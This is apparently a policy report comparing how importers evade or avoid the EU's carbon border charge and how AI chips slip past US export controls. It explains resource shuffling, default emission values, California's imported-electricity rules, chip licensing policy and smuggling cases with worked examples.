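# Evasion of carbon border charges and of AI chip export controls compared

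## What do the two policies require, and what counts as evading them?

A carbon border charge makes importers pay for the greenhouse gases that a foreign factory released in making their goods. An export control on AI chips forbids companies to sell advanced chips to certain buyers, or allows the sale only with a government licence. The European Union has charged for the emissions from producing certain imports since January 2026, under its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022.

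The EU wants to cut emissions without driving its heavy industry abroad, while the United States wants to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers and the Chinese military. Both policies are hard to enforce for much the same reason, which is that they depend on facts customs officers cannot establish by inspecting the goods. Steel made with low emissions looks the same as steel made with high emissions, and chips bound for a data centre in Malaysia look the same as chips that someone will forward to Shenzhen. Officers therefore rely on documents, often written by people with money at stake.

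### The carbon charge

The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) requires heavy industrial plants to surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Allowances cost money, so foreign producers without that cost can undercut EU ones. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the result as carbon leakage, in which companies move production to countries with weaker climate policies, or cheaper and dirtier imports displace EU goods, so emissions move abroad instead of falling. CBAM puts a matching carbon price on the imported goods.

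CBAM covers aluminium, cement, electricity, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel. These are mostly basic materials, so a washing machine containing a lot of steel is still not charged. An importer who brings in more than 50 tonnes of these goods a year must become an "authorised CBAM declarant" or work through a customs representative who is one. The threshold does not apply to electricity or hydrogen. The European Commission estimates that it exempts about 182,000 importers from any obligation.

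The declarant's main task is to state the goods' embedded emissions, the greenhouse gases released in making them, in tonnes of CO2-equivalent per tonne of product. The declarant can arrive at this figure in two ways.

To calculate an actual value, the operator measures the emissions of the whole installation, assigns them to the processes that made the good, and adds the emissions of the input materials. An accredited verifier then checks the result. According to The National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the verifier must visit the plant in the first year and at least once every two years after that, with remote checks allowed in between. The verifier must reach "reasonable assurance" that the figures contain no material misstatement, an auditor's standard that falls some way short of proof. Verifiers may be based in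 the exporting country if a recognised body has accredited them.

A default value is the emissions figure the Commission sets for each country of origin and each CN code, the eight-digit customs code that classifies a good. Importers use it when they have no verified figure. Because a given plant may be dirtier than its national average, the Commission adds a mark-up for everything except electricity, and this mark-up rises over the first years. A clean plant therefore has good reason to pay for a verifier, but a very dirty one may be better off accepting the default.

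The declarant settles the bill in certificates, each worth one tonne of CO2-equivalent. For goods imported in 2026 a certificate costs the quarterly average price of an ETS allowance, and from 2027 it follows the weekly average. In simplified form the charge is:

**Charge = (tonnes imported × embedded emissions per tonne − free-allocation adjustment − carbon price already paid abroad, converted into certificates) × certificate price**

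The free-allocation adjustment exists because EU steelmakers still receive some of their allowances free, up to a benchmark of emissions per tonne of product. The charge would discriminate against importers if they paid for every tonne of emissions while their EU rivals paid for only some, so importers deduct the same free share. Under the schedule the EU legislated in 2023, that share falls from 97.5% of the benchmark in 2026 to zero in 2034.

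For example, an importer might bring in one tonne of steel with embedded emissions of 2.0 tonnes, when the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes and a certificate costs €80. These are illustrative round numbers, not official values. In 2026 the deduction is 1.4 × 0.975 = 1.365 tonnes, so the importer owes certificates for the remaining 0.635 tonnes and pays 0.635 × €80 = €50.80. If the producer had already paid €8 of carbon tax at home on that tonne of steel, this would count as a tenth of a certificate and reduce the bill to €42.80.

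The table extends the same calculation to 2034, assuming no carbon price is paid abroad. It also shows a cleaner plant whose emissions equal the benchmark, for comparison.

| Year | Share of benchmark still free | Charge per tonne of steel, emissions of 2.0 | Charge per tonne of steel, emissions of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €50.80 | €2.80 |
| 2027 | 95% | €53.60 | €5.60 |
| 2028 | 90% | €59.20 | €11.20 |
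| 2029 | 77.5% | €73.20 | €25.20 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €102.32 | €54.32 |
| 2031 | 39% | €116.32 | €68.32 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | €130.32 | €82.32 |
| 2033 | 14% | €144.32 | €96.32 |
| 2034 | 0% | €160.00 | €112.00 |

The gap between the two plants is €48 in every year. People often describe CBAM as charging only 2.5% of the full price in 2026, and for a plant at the benchmark that is correct. But the deduction depends on the benchmark and not on what the importer declares, so every tonne of emissions that drops out of a declaration saves a full certificate from the first year onward. The phase-in softens the charge without softening the reward for appearing cleaner. (Different ways of making steel can have different benchmarks, so the comparison holds only between plants that share one.)

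From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers had to report emissions but not pay the charge. They became liable for it on goods imported from 1 January 2026. Certificates go on sale in February 2027, and the first annual declarations, covering 2026, are due by 30 September 2027. As of December 2026, importers have almost a year of liabilities, but no authority has yet had annual declarations to check. Any claim so far about how much of the charge importers evade is therefore a forecast, or an inference from the reporting period or from other schemes.

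On 1 December 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament reached a provisional political agreement to strengthen the mechanism, according to the Council of the European Union's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). The agreement would extend the charge to 417 more product codes from January 2028 and add powers against circumvention, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Both institutions must still formally adopt it, and it enters into force 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal. The United Kingdom has scheduled its own carbon border charge for January 2027.

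### The chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American export controls. Whether a sale needs a licence generally depends on the item's classification, the country it is going to, the user and the use, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

For AI chips, classification depends mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main control covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some less powerful chips that have high performance for their area. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of the 2023 AI boom, has a TPP of about 15,800. The controls also cover servers that contain such chips.

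A licence is BIS's permission for a specific transaction. The exporter applies, stating what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose, and BIS decides together with other agencies. The decision depends almost entirely on the policy under which they review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", as the law firm Fenwick puts it, refusal is almost certain, while an applicant has a real chance under "case-by-case" review.

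The presumption of denial applies to most advanced chips for buyers in China (including Hong Kong), Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. It also applies to buyers elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence for goods that other buyers can get without one. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 143 additions to that list in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

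A listed company can get around the list by buying through an affiliate that is not on it. In September 2025 BIS published an "Affiliates Rule" extending the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule within two months, during trade talks with China, and moved the effective date to 10 November 2026.

A chip's destination matters even when the buyer is not Chinese. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS cited the risk of diversion, which is the movement of a chip from its declared buyer or location to a forbidden one. The same rule restored older licence requirements for several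 larger groups of countries and, for the first time, required a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The rules on which chips China may buy have changed direction several times. In October 2022, BIS cut off China's access to the Nvidia A100 and anything stronger. Nvidia released slower versions that stayed under the limits, and BIS widened the limits in October 2023 to cover them. Nvidia then designed the even weaker H20 for the Chinese market. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July along with sales of AMD's comparable MI308, and then announced that the government would take 15% of the proceeds.

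In its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different access to chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026.

The largest relaxation began on 8 December 2025, when President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both limits, but Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H200, exceeds them.

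The conditions are strict. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that total shipments of the model to China and Macau will not be more than half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from the shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that no prohibited party can use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list the remote users in China and seven other countries. The policy applies only to exports from the United States. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, chips for Chinese buyers first go to the United States, where the importer pays a 25% tariff.

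As of December 2026, an American company may lawfully sell three kinds of chip to a Chinese company. It may sell chips below the control thresholds without a licence, if neither the buyer nor the use is restricted. With a licence from BIS, it may sell the H200, the MI325X and weaker chips that meet the January conditions. It may also sell the H20 and MI308 under the permissions the administration revived in July 2025. The January conditions suit the H20 poorly because they tie sales in China to sales in the United States, and Nvidia built the H20 for China. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to stronger chips. Morrison Foerster do not list the H200 policy among the changes BIS made in November 2026.

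Fewer chips have reached China than US law permits. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal" (*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). By then much of the resistance came from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import permits that the Chinese government granted one by one. Each company was understood to have American approval for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

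On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that Nvidia had sold them $2.4 billion worth of these products in the quarter to 25 October. It also reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission to import them in bulk. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of its market price. Either most of the stock was not part of those sales or the count is too high.

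### Evasion, avoidance and leakage

Evasion means escaping a charge or control by breaking the law. An importer evades CBAM by declaring that steel came from a cleaner plant than the one that made it. In November 2025, US prosecutors announced the indictment of four people for allegedly buying controlled chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had no real role in the chip industry. According to Morrison Foerster, the prosecutors allege that the group wrote fake contracts showing buyers in Malaysia and Thailand and sent the chips to China.

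Avoidance means lawfully escaping a policy in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a foreign steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty one can send the clean plant's output to Europe and sell the dirty plant's output elsewhere, a practice called resource shuffling. All its documents are accurate and it pays a lower charge, but the two plants emit the same amount as before.

Until recently, the counterpart for chips was renting. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could use them over a network in another country's data centre. This was legal because BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

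The renting case also shows that the line between evasion and avoidance can move. Some of what the companies did in October 2026 may need a licence if they do it again in December. The EU is redrawing its own line too. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to treat artificially rearranging a supply chain to obtain a lower default value as a form of circumvention. The Commission also uses these terms more loosely than this report does. Under "circumvention and avoidance" it discusses both false emission figures, which are fraud, and the redirection of clean goods to Europe, which is not.

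Leakage is the amount of a policy's effect that is lost through any route, lawful or not, whereas evasion and avoidance are things people do. If a European maker of steel parts closes because a foreign rival uses steel on which nobody has paid a carbon price, the emissions that reappear abroad are carbon leakage, measured in tonnes. This can happen without anyone breaking or bending a rule. If a Chinese AI company trains a model partly on smuggled chips and partly on rented ones, the leakage is their combined computing power. Analysts commonly express it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same power. Licensed H200 sales do not count as leakage because the US government chose to allow them, though they may well weaken the controls.

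For each evasion route, it matters whether an agency can observe it and whether the agency can close it. An agency can observe a route if it has, or can demand, records or inspections that would distinguish the trade from honest business. It can close the route if it has the legal power to forbid the trade or charge for it, and the means to apply that power where the trade takes place.

Whether regulators can detect a practice and whether the rules prohibit it are separate questions. Before November 2026, BIS had no rule to stop Chinese customers from renting chips from a cloud company in Malaysia, even if the company told BIS who they were. Chip smuggling has been clearly illegal since 2022, but the shipments are hard to find. Resource shuffling poses a different problem, because customs officers can see the low-emissions steel arrive and find no errors in its paperwork.

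## How does resource shuffling lower the carbon charge without lowering emissions?

Suppose a country makes 10 million tonnes (Mt) of steel a year. Electric furnaces that melt scrap make 3 Mt of it and release 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. Blast furnaces make the other 7 Mt and release 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. Together they emit 15.5 Mt of CO2. The country sells 2 Mt of steel to the EU and 8 Mt at home or elsewhere.

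If the exports to the EU have the same mix as the country's whole output, they average 1.55 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and account for 3.1 Mt of CO2. At €80 a certificate, and ignoring free allocation, importers owe €248 million. But the exporters could fill all the European orders from the electric furnaces and sell blast-furnace steel to the customers who used to get the cleaner steel. The 2 Mt of exports would then account for only 1.0 Mt of CO2, and importers would owe €80 million, but total emissions would stay the same because every furnace would run as before.

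| | Average mix sent to the EU | Only clean steel sent to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 from the 2 Mt sold to the EU | 3.1 Mt | 1.0 Mt |
| CO2 from the 8 Mt sold elsewhere | 12.4 Mt | 14.5 Mt |
| Total CO2 | 15.5 Mt | 15.5 Mt |
| Charge at €80 a tonne | €248 million | €80 million |

The exporters have replaced 1.4 Mt of blast-furnace steel with electric-furnace steel. Each replaced tonne takes 1.5 tonnes of CO2 off the European bill, which saves €120, and 1.4 million times €120 is the whole saving of €168 million. In general:

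**Saving = tonnes swapped × (dirtier plant's emissions per tonne − cleaner plant's emissions per tonne) × certificate price**

A swap pays whenever rearranging a tonne costs less than it saves, and it needs no false emissions figures.

Shuffling can also raise emissions later. In the example, the average charge on a tonne of imported steel falls from €124 to €40, while an EU blast furnace emitting 2.0 tonnes per tonne of steel would pay €160 per tonne of steel once its free allowances ran out. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the member states' negotiating position of 12 June, warns that such imports could make EU plants unviable and move their production abroad. If the exporting country's electric furnaces are already running at full capacity, its blast furnaces will make the extra steel, whichever steel the country ships to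 Europe.

Free allocation makes some shuffling less profitable in the early years. The EU sets a much lower benchmark for steel made from scrap than for blast-furnace steel, so an importer who switches from blast-furnace steel to scrap steel loses most of the deduction. With illustrative benchmarks of 0.1 and 1.4 tonnes, the same swap of 1.4 Mt saves about €26 million in 2026, €93 million in 2030 and the full €168 million in 2034. Free allocation generally does not reduce the gain from swapping steel between an inefficient blast furnace and an efficient one, because both have the same benchmark.

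### What limits the practice

The amount of clean steel a country makes limits how far shuffling can cut the charge. If the country in the example sold 4 Mt to the EU instead of 2 Mt, its electric furnaces could fill only three-quarters of the orders. The exports would carry 3.5 Mt of CO2, against 6.2 Mt for the average mix, so shuffling would cut the charge by 44% instead of 68%. A country that sold all its steel to the EU could not shuffle at all. If a country's exporters had always sent the EU electric-furnace steel, importers would pay a low charge on it, but this would not be shuffling because no steel had been redirected.

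Freight costs also limit shuffling. An inland electric furnace that has always supplied local builders would have to send its steel to a port, while a blast furnace on the coast sent steel inland to replace it. When the swap saves €120 a tonne, the saving covers the freight for many such swaps. At a certificate price of €20, the swap would save only €30 a tonne, which would cover the freight for far fewer. Shuffling therefore becomes more profitable as the carbon price rises, which is also when the EU most needs the charge to work.

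Buyers are also particular about their steel. Carmakers approve each mill's steel separately and may take months to accept a new supplier. Long-term contracts commit some mills to customers for years. Scrap contains copper and tin, which are hard to remove and make the recycled steel unsuitable for some of the thin sheet in car bodies. Many electric furnaces instead make reinforcing bars and beams, which an exporter cannot use to fill an order for car sheet.

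A company with both electric and blast furnaces can rearrange its own deliveries. Separate companies will end up doing much the same without any plan, because importers who face a charge will pay a little more for steel from electric furnaces. That steel will go to Europe, and other customers will buy from the blast furnaces.

### California's imported electricity

California has charged for the emissions from imported electricity since 2013. According to the legal reference site LPDD, the company that first delivers the power to the state's grid is liable unless the power comes from a state whose carbon market is linked to California's. IEMAC (2022), a committee of independent experts that advises the state on its carbon market, writes that importers surrender allowances based on the emissions intensity of their power.

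Electricity is easier to shuffle than steel because the power does not have to be rerouted. Power from every plant mixes on the western grid, and an importer's contracts determine which plants it can name as its source. Coal power releases about one tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour. If an importer does not name a plant, California applies a default of 0.428 tonnes, close to the figure for a gas plant. An importer that replaced a coal contract with power from an unnamed source could therefore cut its carbon charge by more than half, even if the coal plant kept running at full output for customers in Arizona.

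The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board, anticipated this and made shuffling illegal. It defined the offence as "any plan, scheme, or artifice" to get credit for emissions cuts that had not occurred. It also required companies to attest, under penalty of perjury, that they had not shuffled. Power companies complained that they could not tell the offence from normal trading. In August 2012 Philip Moeller, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, wrote to the governor with concerns about the rule's effect on western electricity markets. The board suspended the attestation, published thirteen exceptions later that year and eventually wrote them into the regulation.

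The exceptions were broad. One covered many contracts of up to twelve months. Another covered utilities that gave up coal power to comply with a separate Californian law, which barred them from making new long-term commitments to high-emission plants. These utilities also benefited under the carbon market, whether or not the coal plant closed.

Several California utilities sold their shares in coal plants outside the state. Southern California Edison sold its 48% share of two units at the Four Corners plant in New Mexico to Arizona Public Service at the end of 2013. Those units kept running, but their emissions dropped out of California's accounts. Arizona Public Service did close three older units at the same site as part of its plans for the plant, so some of the reduction was real. Los Angeles sold its share of the Navajo plant in Arizona to a co-owner in 2016, and the plant kept burning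 coal until it closed in 2019.

*Resource Shuffling and the California Carbon Market* (Cullenward and Weiskopf, 2013) gives the best-known estimate of the resulting leakage. Based on the coal power that Californian utilities could drop under the exceptions, it estimates that leakage could reach 108 to 187 Mt of CO2 by 2020. The calculation was made in the market's first year, so it shows how much leakage the rules permitted, not how much later occurred. It also depends on what would have happened to the coal plants anyway. Cheap gas was already pushing many of them towards closure, and a plant would stop adding to leakage once it would have closed anyway.

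Bushnell, Chen and Zaragoza-Watkins (2014) also simulated the western electricity market in *Downstream Regulation of CO2 Emissions in California's Electricity Sector*, comparing California's rule with other ways of regulating the same power. They found that reshuffling would defeat much of the rule's purpose unless something other than price kept importers with their existing suppliers. The legal ban on reshuffling was supposed to do this, but the board then added many exceptions to it.

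*Border Carbon Adjustments When Carbon Intensity Varies across Producers* (Fowlie, Petersen and Reguant, 2021) also uses a computer model to study California. Its *Online Appendix* (2021) groups the western grid into four regions: California, the Northwest, the Southwest and the Rockies. A model with four regions can represent the limits on moving power between them, but not every congested line or long-term contract within each one, so models like this probably make swapping look somewhat easier than it is.

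The observed data are harder to interpret than the models. Coal supplied about 7.5% of California's electricity in 2012 and under 3% in 2020, according to the California Energy Commission. Successful shuffling would produce this decline, but so would a real move away from coal. Telling them apart requires estimating how much each coal plant outside the state would have run if California had not charged for carbon.

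Resource shuffling can happen without anyone intending it, as it did in the clearest observed case. In 2014 California's grid operator opened a market that selects the cheapest available plants across several states every few minutes. Its software took account of California's carbon price, so it tended to assign hydropower and other clean output to California, while coal and gas plants supplied customers elsewhere. The Air Resources Board responded by, in effect, charging for average emissions instead of tracing the power to particular plants. It recalculated the emissions from these imports at the default rate, subtracted what companies had reported, and retired allowances to cover the difference.

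IEMAC expects the potential for leakage to grow as California's rules tighten and allowance prices rise. The EU starts with a higher carbon price than California had in 2013, but its importers have to move physical goods, which should slow them down.

### Steel and aluminium sold to the EU

Until importers file their first annual declarations, the evidence on resource shuffling into the EU consists of models of what exporters will do and data on how plants make their metal.

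Chinese steelmakers appear to have a lot of room to shuffle. China made about a billion tonnes of crude steel in 2023, roughly a tenth of it in electric furnaces, according to the World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures* (2024). That tenth is around 100 Mt, more than twice what the EU imports from all countries. If tonnage were the only constraint, China could supply all its steel exports to Europe from electric furnaces many times over, but much of this steel goes into reinforcing bars for Chinese buildings, so the grades Europe wants are scarcer. This is an estimate, based on output, of what exporters could do, not evidence that they have done it.

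Clausing et al. (2025) combine production data with a model of global trade in steel and aluminium. They find that poorer and richer countries emit similar amounts of CO2 per tonne of metal, even after allowing for differences in production methods, scale and ownership. To find trade at risk of resource shuffling, regulators therefore have to look at how much a country's plants differ from one another, not at how rich the country is. The paper's conclusions about who gains from CBAM come from simulations of carbon pricing with and without border charges.

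Sending hydropowered aluminium to Europe and coal-powered aluminium elsewhere currently saves importers very little, because CBAM counts only direct emissions for aluminium and leaves out those from generating the electricity. Turning alumina into metal takes so much electricity that the power source accounts for most of the difference in emissions between smelters. The smelting process itself releases roughly 1.5 to 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of aluminium, while coal-fired electricity can add more than ten. Shuffling could therefore save importers much more if CBAM also counted emissions from electricity.

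The EU has avoided one kind of shuffling in aluminium by not charging for most of the emissions. If it starts charging for emissions from electricity, and two smelters differ by ten tonnes of CO2 per tonne of aluminium, the charge on their metal will differ by €800 per tonne at €80 a certificate, far more than the cost of moving the metal.

Aluminium exporters can already lower their carbon charge by choosing which metal to send to Europe. CBAM assigns zero emissions to "pre-consumer scrap", the offcuts that factories remelt before any product reaches a customer. An exporter can therefore send Europe goods made from offcuts and sell newly smelted metal elsewhere. These imports have an advantage over EU goods because EU producers have already paid a carbon price on the metal in their own offcuts. The Council of the EU proposed counting the emissions of pre-consumer steel and aluminium scrap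 used in goods covered by CBAM. That would remove much of the gain from this swap, though exporters could still reserve metal recycled from old cars and cans for Europe.

### Is shuffling just ordinary trade?

It is normal for companies to sell goods to whoever values them most. A farm with some organic fields sells the organic crop where people pay extra for it. Under CBAM, Europe charges less for low-emission steel, so it would be odd to accuse exporters of abuse for sending it there. This financial advantage may also lead companies to build more clean plants, which is one purpose of the charge.

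The last part of this argument depends on how much clean steel already exists. In the example, electric furnaces make 3 Mt and Europe buys 2 Mt. The furnaces' owners compete for the European orders, because whoever loses has to sell the remaining 1 Mt without a premium. This pushes the premium down towards the cost of rearranging deliveries, so a company thinking of building another electric furnace gains almost nothing from CBAM. If Europe instead bought 4 Mt, some of it would have to come from blast furnaces. That steel would bear a charge of €160 a tonne, while electric-furnace steel would bear €40 and sell at the same price. Clean steel would then earn a premium of up to €120 a tonne, which might justify building the new furnace.

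So shuffling is mostly a problem while the markets that charge for carbon are small compared with the supply of clean goods. It should shrink as more countries adopt similar charges, because exporters will have fewer places to send their dirty output. That prospect seems to me the best answer to the claim that any shuffling proves CBAM has failed, though some European steelmakers may go out of business in the meantime.

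### Charging everyone the country's average

The simplest remedy is to stop using emissions figures for individual plants. If the EU charged all steel from the example country at the national average of 1.55 tonnes, importers would owe €248 million whichever furnaces supplied them. Nobody would gain from a swap, and the EU would not need to know where the rest of the country's steel went.

CBAM's default values are already similar to this average. Under the June text, they would usually equal the exporting country's average emissions plus a mark-up, reports SteelOrbis, a steel industry news service. Where reliable data are lacking, the EU would base them on the highest-emitting exporters. But an average stops shuffling only if it is compulsory, and importers can use an actual value instead. With a 10% mark-up, the default in the example would be about 1.7 tonnes, so importers would declare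 actual emissions for electric-furnace steel and use the default for the rest.

A compulsory average would be hard on clean producers. An electric furnace in the example would pay €124 a tonne instead of €40, and a blast furnace would pay €124 instead of €160. Clausing et al. point out that clean producers in poorer countries stand to gain from CBAM, and give the example of Mozambique, whose aluminium smelting runs largely on hydropower. A national average would matter less there, where most of the output is clean, than for a clean plant in a country full of dirty ones. (Mozambique's advantage would also depend on the EU counting emissions from electricity, which it does not yet do for aluminium.)

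Basing the charge on a national average also weakens the incentive to invest in cutting emissions. Suppose a blast furnace makes 1 Mt of steel a year, sells all of it to Europe and halves its emissions from 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel to 1.0. If the charge is based on actual emissions, it falls by €80 million. If it is based on a national average, that average falls only from 1.55 to 1.45, and the charge on the plant's exports falls by €8 million. Other steelmakers in the country get the same reduction on every tonne they send to Europe without cutting their own emissions.

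Mehling and Ritz (2023) make this argument against default intensities in general. They say that basing a border charge on defaults "runs counter to the economic logic of carbon pricing" because it distorts the incentive to cut emissions. They argue that asking producers to prove their actual emissions has further economic benefits and improves the charge's legal prospects, but they accept that it is harder to administer and creates a risk of avoidance.

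A rule that charged every foreign plant at its country's average would invite a legal complaint of discrimination, because EU steel plants pay for their own measured emissions under the ETS. The United States made a similar distinction in the 1990s, when its pollution standards for petrol let most domestic refiners use their own historical figures as a baseline but held foreign refiners to a standard one. Venezuela and Brazil complained, and in 1996 the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled that the difference was unjustifiable discrimination.

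Supporters of national averages can reply that they give governments a reason to clean up whole industries, and that a precise incentive does little if exporters respond by changing where they send their goods. I find the first argument weak, since a government may not care much about a charge on a small part of its steel. The second is stronger for countries with plenty of spare clean output, where exporters can respond to the charge without building anything.

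The EU could also average emissions across each company's plants instead of across a country. A firm that cleaned up any of its furnaces would get the whole benefit, and sending Europe its cleanest steel would not lower its charge. But the EU would need verified figures from plants that export nothing to Europe, and companies could lower their averages by selling their dirty plants, much as Californian utilities sold their shares in coal plants.

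### The EU's rule on "harmful resource shuffling"

The Council of the EU chose a narrower remedy in June 2026. Importers could still use actual values for most goods, but would have to meet extra conditions to use them for combinations of product and country where the risk of shuffling is high.

The European Commission would first examine customs records, CBAM declarations and other information. It would identify risky combinations by how much emissions vary among the imports, how large the trade is and how much exporters stand to gain. The preamble also lists the exporting country's climate ambition as a factor. The Commission would then set conditions for the foreign plants and specify the evidence that importers must provide. If the evidence fell short, the importer would have to use the default value.

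In the example, that fallback would raise the charge on electric-furnace steel from €40 a tonne, based on its actual emissions, to about €136, based on a default with a 10% mark-up. It would also remove the reason to shuffle, since any other steel from that country would be charged at the same default. The Council's rule is in effect a compulsory average, with an exemption for exporters who can show that they are not shuffling.

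The proof required depends on how harmful shuffling is defined. The Council describes it as a practice of companies that control several production sites with materially different emissions. These companies purposefully send their cleanest goods to the EU, have no "structural decarbonisation strategy" for the rest of their output, and do not face a carbon price comparable to the EU's. A company whose only plant is clean would fall outside this description, which answers much of the complaint about punishing clean producers.

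The description also leaves a large gap, because it covers only companies that control both kinds of site. If one company owned the electric furnaces in the example and another owned the blast furnaces, importers would still save €168 million and emissions would still be 15.5 Mt. The Council says abusive practices are not limited to its examples, so the Commission might still try to act against such cases, but it would have trouble showing abuse by two unrelated firms that were each selling to their best customer. A company that owned both kinds of site could also split itself in two to fall outside the description.

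The decarbonisation test may be easy to pass without cutting emissions. A steelmaker can publish a plan to replace its blast furnaces by 2040 and keep using them until then. How easy the test is will largely depend on whether the Commission asks for plans or for evidence of construction and falling emissions, which the June text leaves to later rules.

To tell whether a company is shuffling, an official also needs to know about the goods it did not send to Europe. But the Council wants verification reports to leave out emissions data that are not needed to establish the imported goods' emissions, because such data can be commercially sensitive. It would also let plant operators give importers only a summary showing that they meet the extra conditions. These protections are reasonable for honest companies, but importers would have to vouch for facts about another company's business that they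 may not have seen in full.

EUROFER, the European steelmakers' association, thinks the June text is too weak for a different reason. According to SteelOrbis, it complains that the measures mainly correct shuffling and do not prevent it. This is only partly fair, because the Commission could list a product and country where shuffling was likely, even if none had happened yet, and importers would then have to prove their case before using actual values. But exporters would still be free to shuffle anything not on the list, as EUROFER's complaint implies. The Council gave the Commission three months from the law's entry into force to submit draft rules to a committee of member states. Even if the Commission meets that deadline, importers will have been liable for the charge for more than a year before the first list exists.

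Action against resource shuffling survived the negotiations with the European Parliament. The provisional deal of 1 December strengthens the Commission's ability to tackle harmful resource shuffling, according to the Council's account in Silva (2026), *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) mentions new ways to tighten enforcement against abusive practices, but not shuffling specifically. EUbusiness refers to better traceability and action against abuse where there is evidence of it. Traceability helps to catch importers who name the wrong plant, but importers can shuffle resources while naming the plant correctly.

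The institutions had not published the full text by 2 December, so it is unclear whether the deal keeps the three-month deadline, the fallback to default values or the requirement that a company control several sites. The negotiators changed other parts of the June text. The law will take effect 20 days after publication instead of three, and Silva reports that an emergency exemption Parliament had rejected in September came back with a new condition. The summaries confirm that the Commission will get some power over shuffling, but not that this will be the power the Council described in June.

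## How can an importer understate a good's emissions?

An importer can understate the emissions of its steel by declaring a false figure. This can secure the same low charge as resource shuffling, in which a company actually sends Europe its cleaner steel, but without redirecting any steel. It is evasion, and an official who knew which furnace the steel came from could prove it.

An importer can declare a false figure because officials usually do not know the good's actual emissions. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), which accompanied its proposal to strengthen CBAM, gives two reasons why false figures are hard to catch. Goods with very different emissions can share a CN code, so the code on the customs papers does not show whether a declared figure is plausible. Also, nobody can confirm that a shipment came from the plant named in the declaration. The Commission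 missed both problems when it first proposed CBAM in 2021. It had no data then on how much emissions vary within a code, and it did not see how hard the supply chains were to trace until it was building the registry that holds the declarations.

### Different goods under one code

Most of cement's emissions come from one ingredient, clinker. Manufacturers make it by heating limestone and clay in a kiln, where both the fuel and the limestone give off CO2. They then grind the clinker with gypsum and often with cheaper materials such as slag, fly ash or unburnt limestone, which add little CO2.

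Suppose a kiln releases 0.85 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. A tonne of cement with 95% clinker then carries about 0.81 tonnes of CO2, and a tonne with 65% clinker carries about 0.55. An importer who declares the 95% cement as 65% cement hides about 0.255 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement, which saves about €20 at €80 a certificate. These figures are illustrative, not official. On a shipload of 30,000 tonnes, the importer would save about €610,000, even though the declaration would give the correct code, weight, country and plant.

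If the importer's deduction for free allocation depends on the declared clinker content, understating that content saves less at first, as with scrap steel. With an illustrative benchmark of 0.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker, the saving is about €4 per tonne of cement in 2026, €12 in 2030 and the full €20 in 2034.

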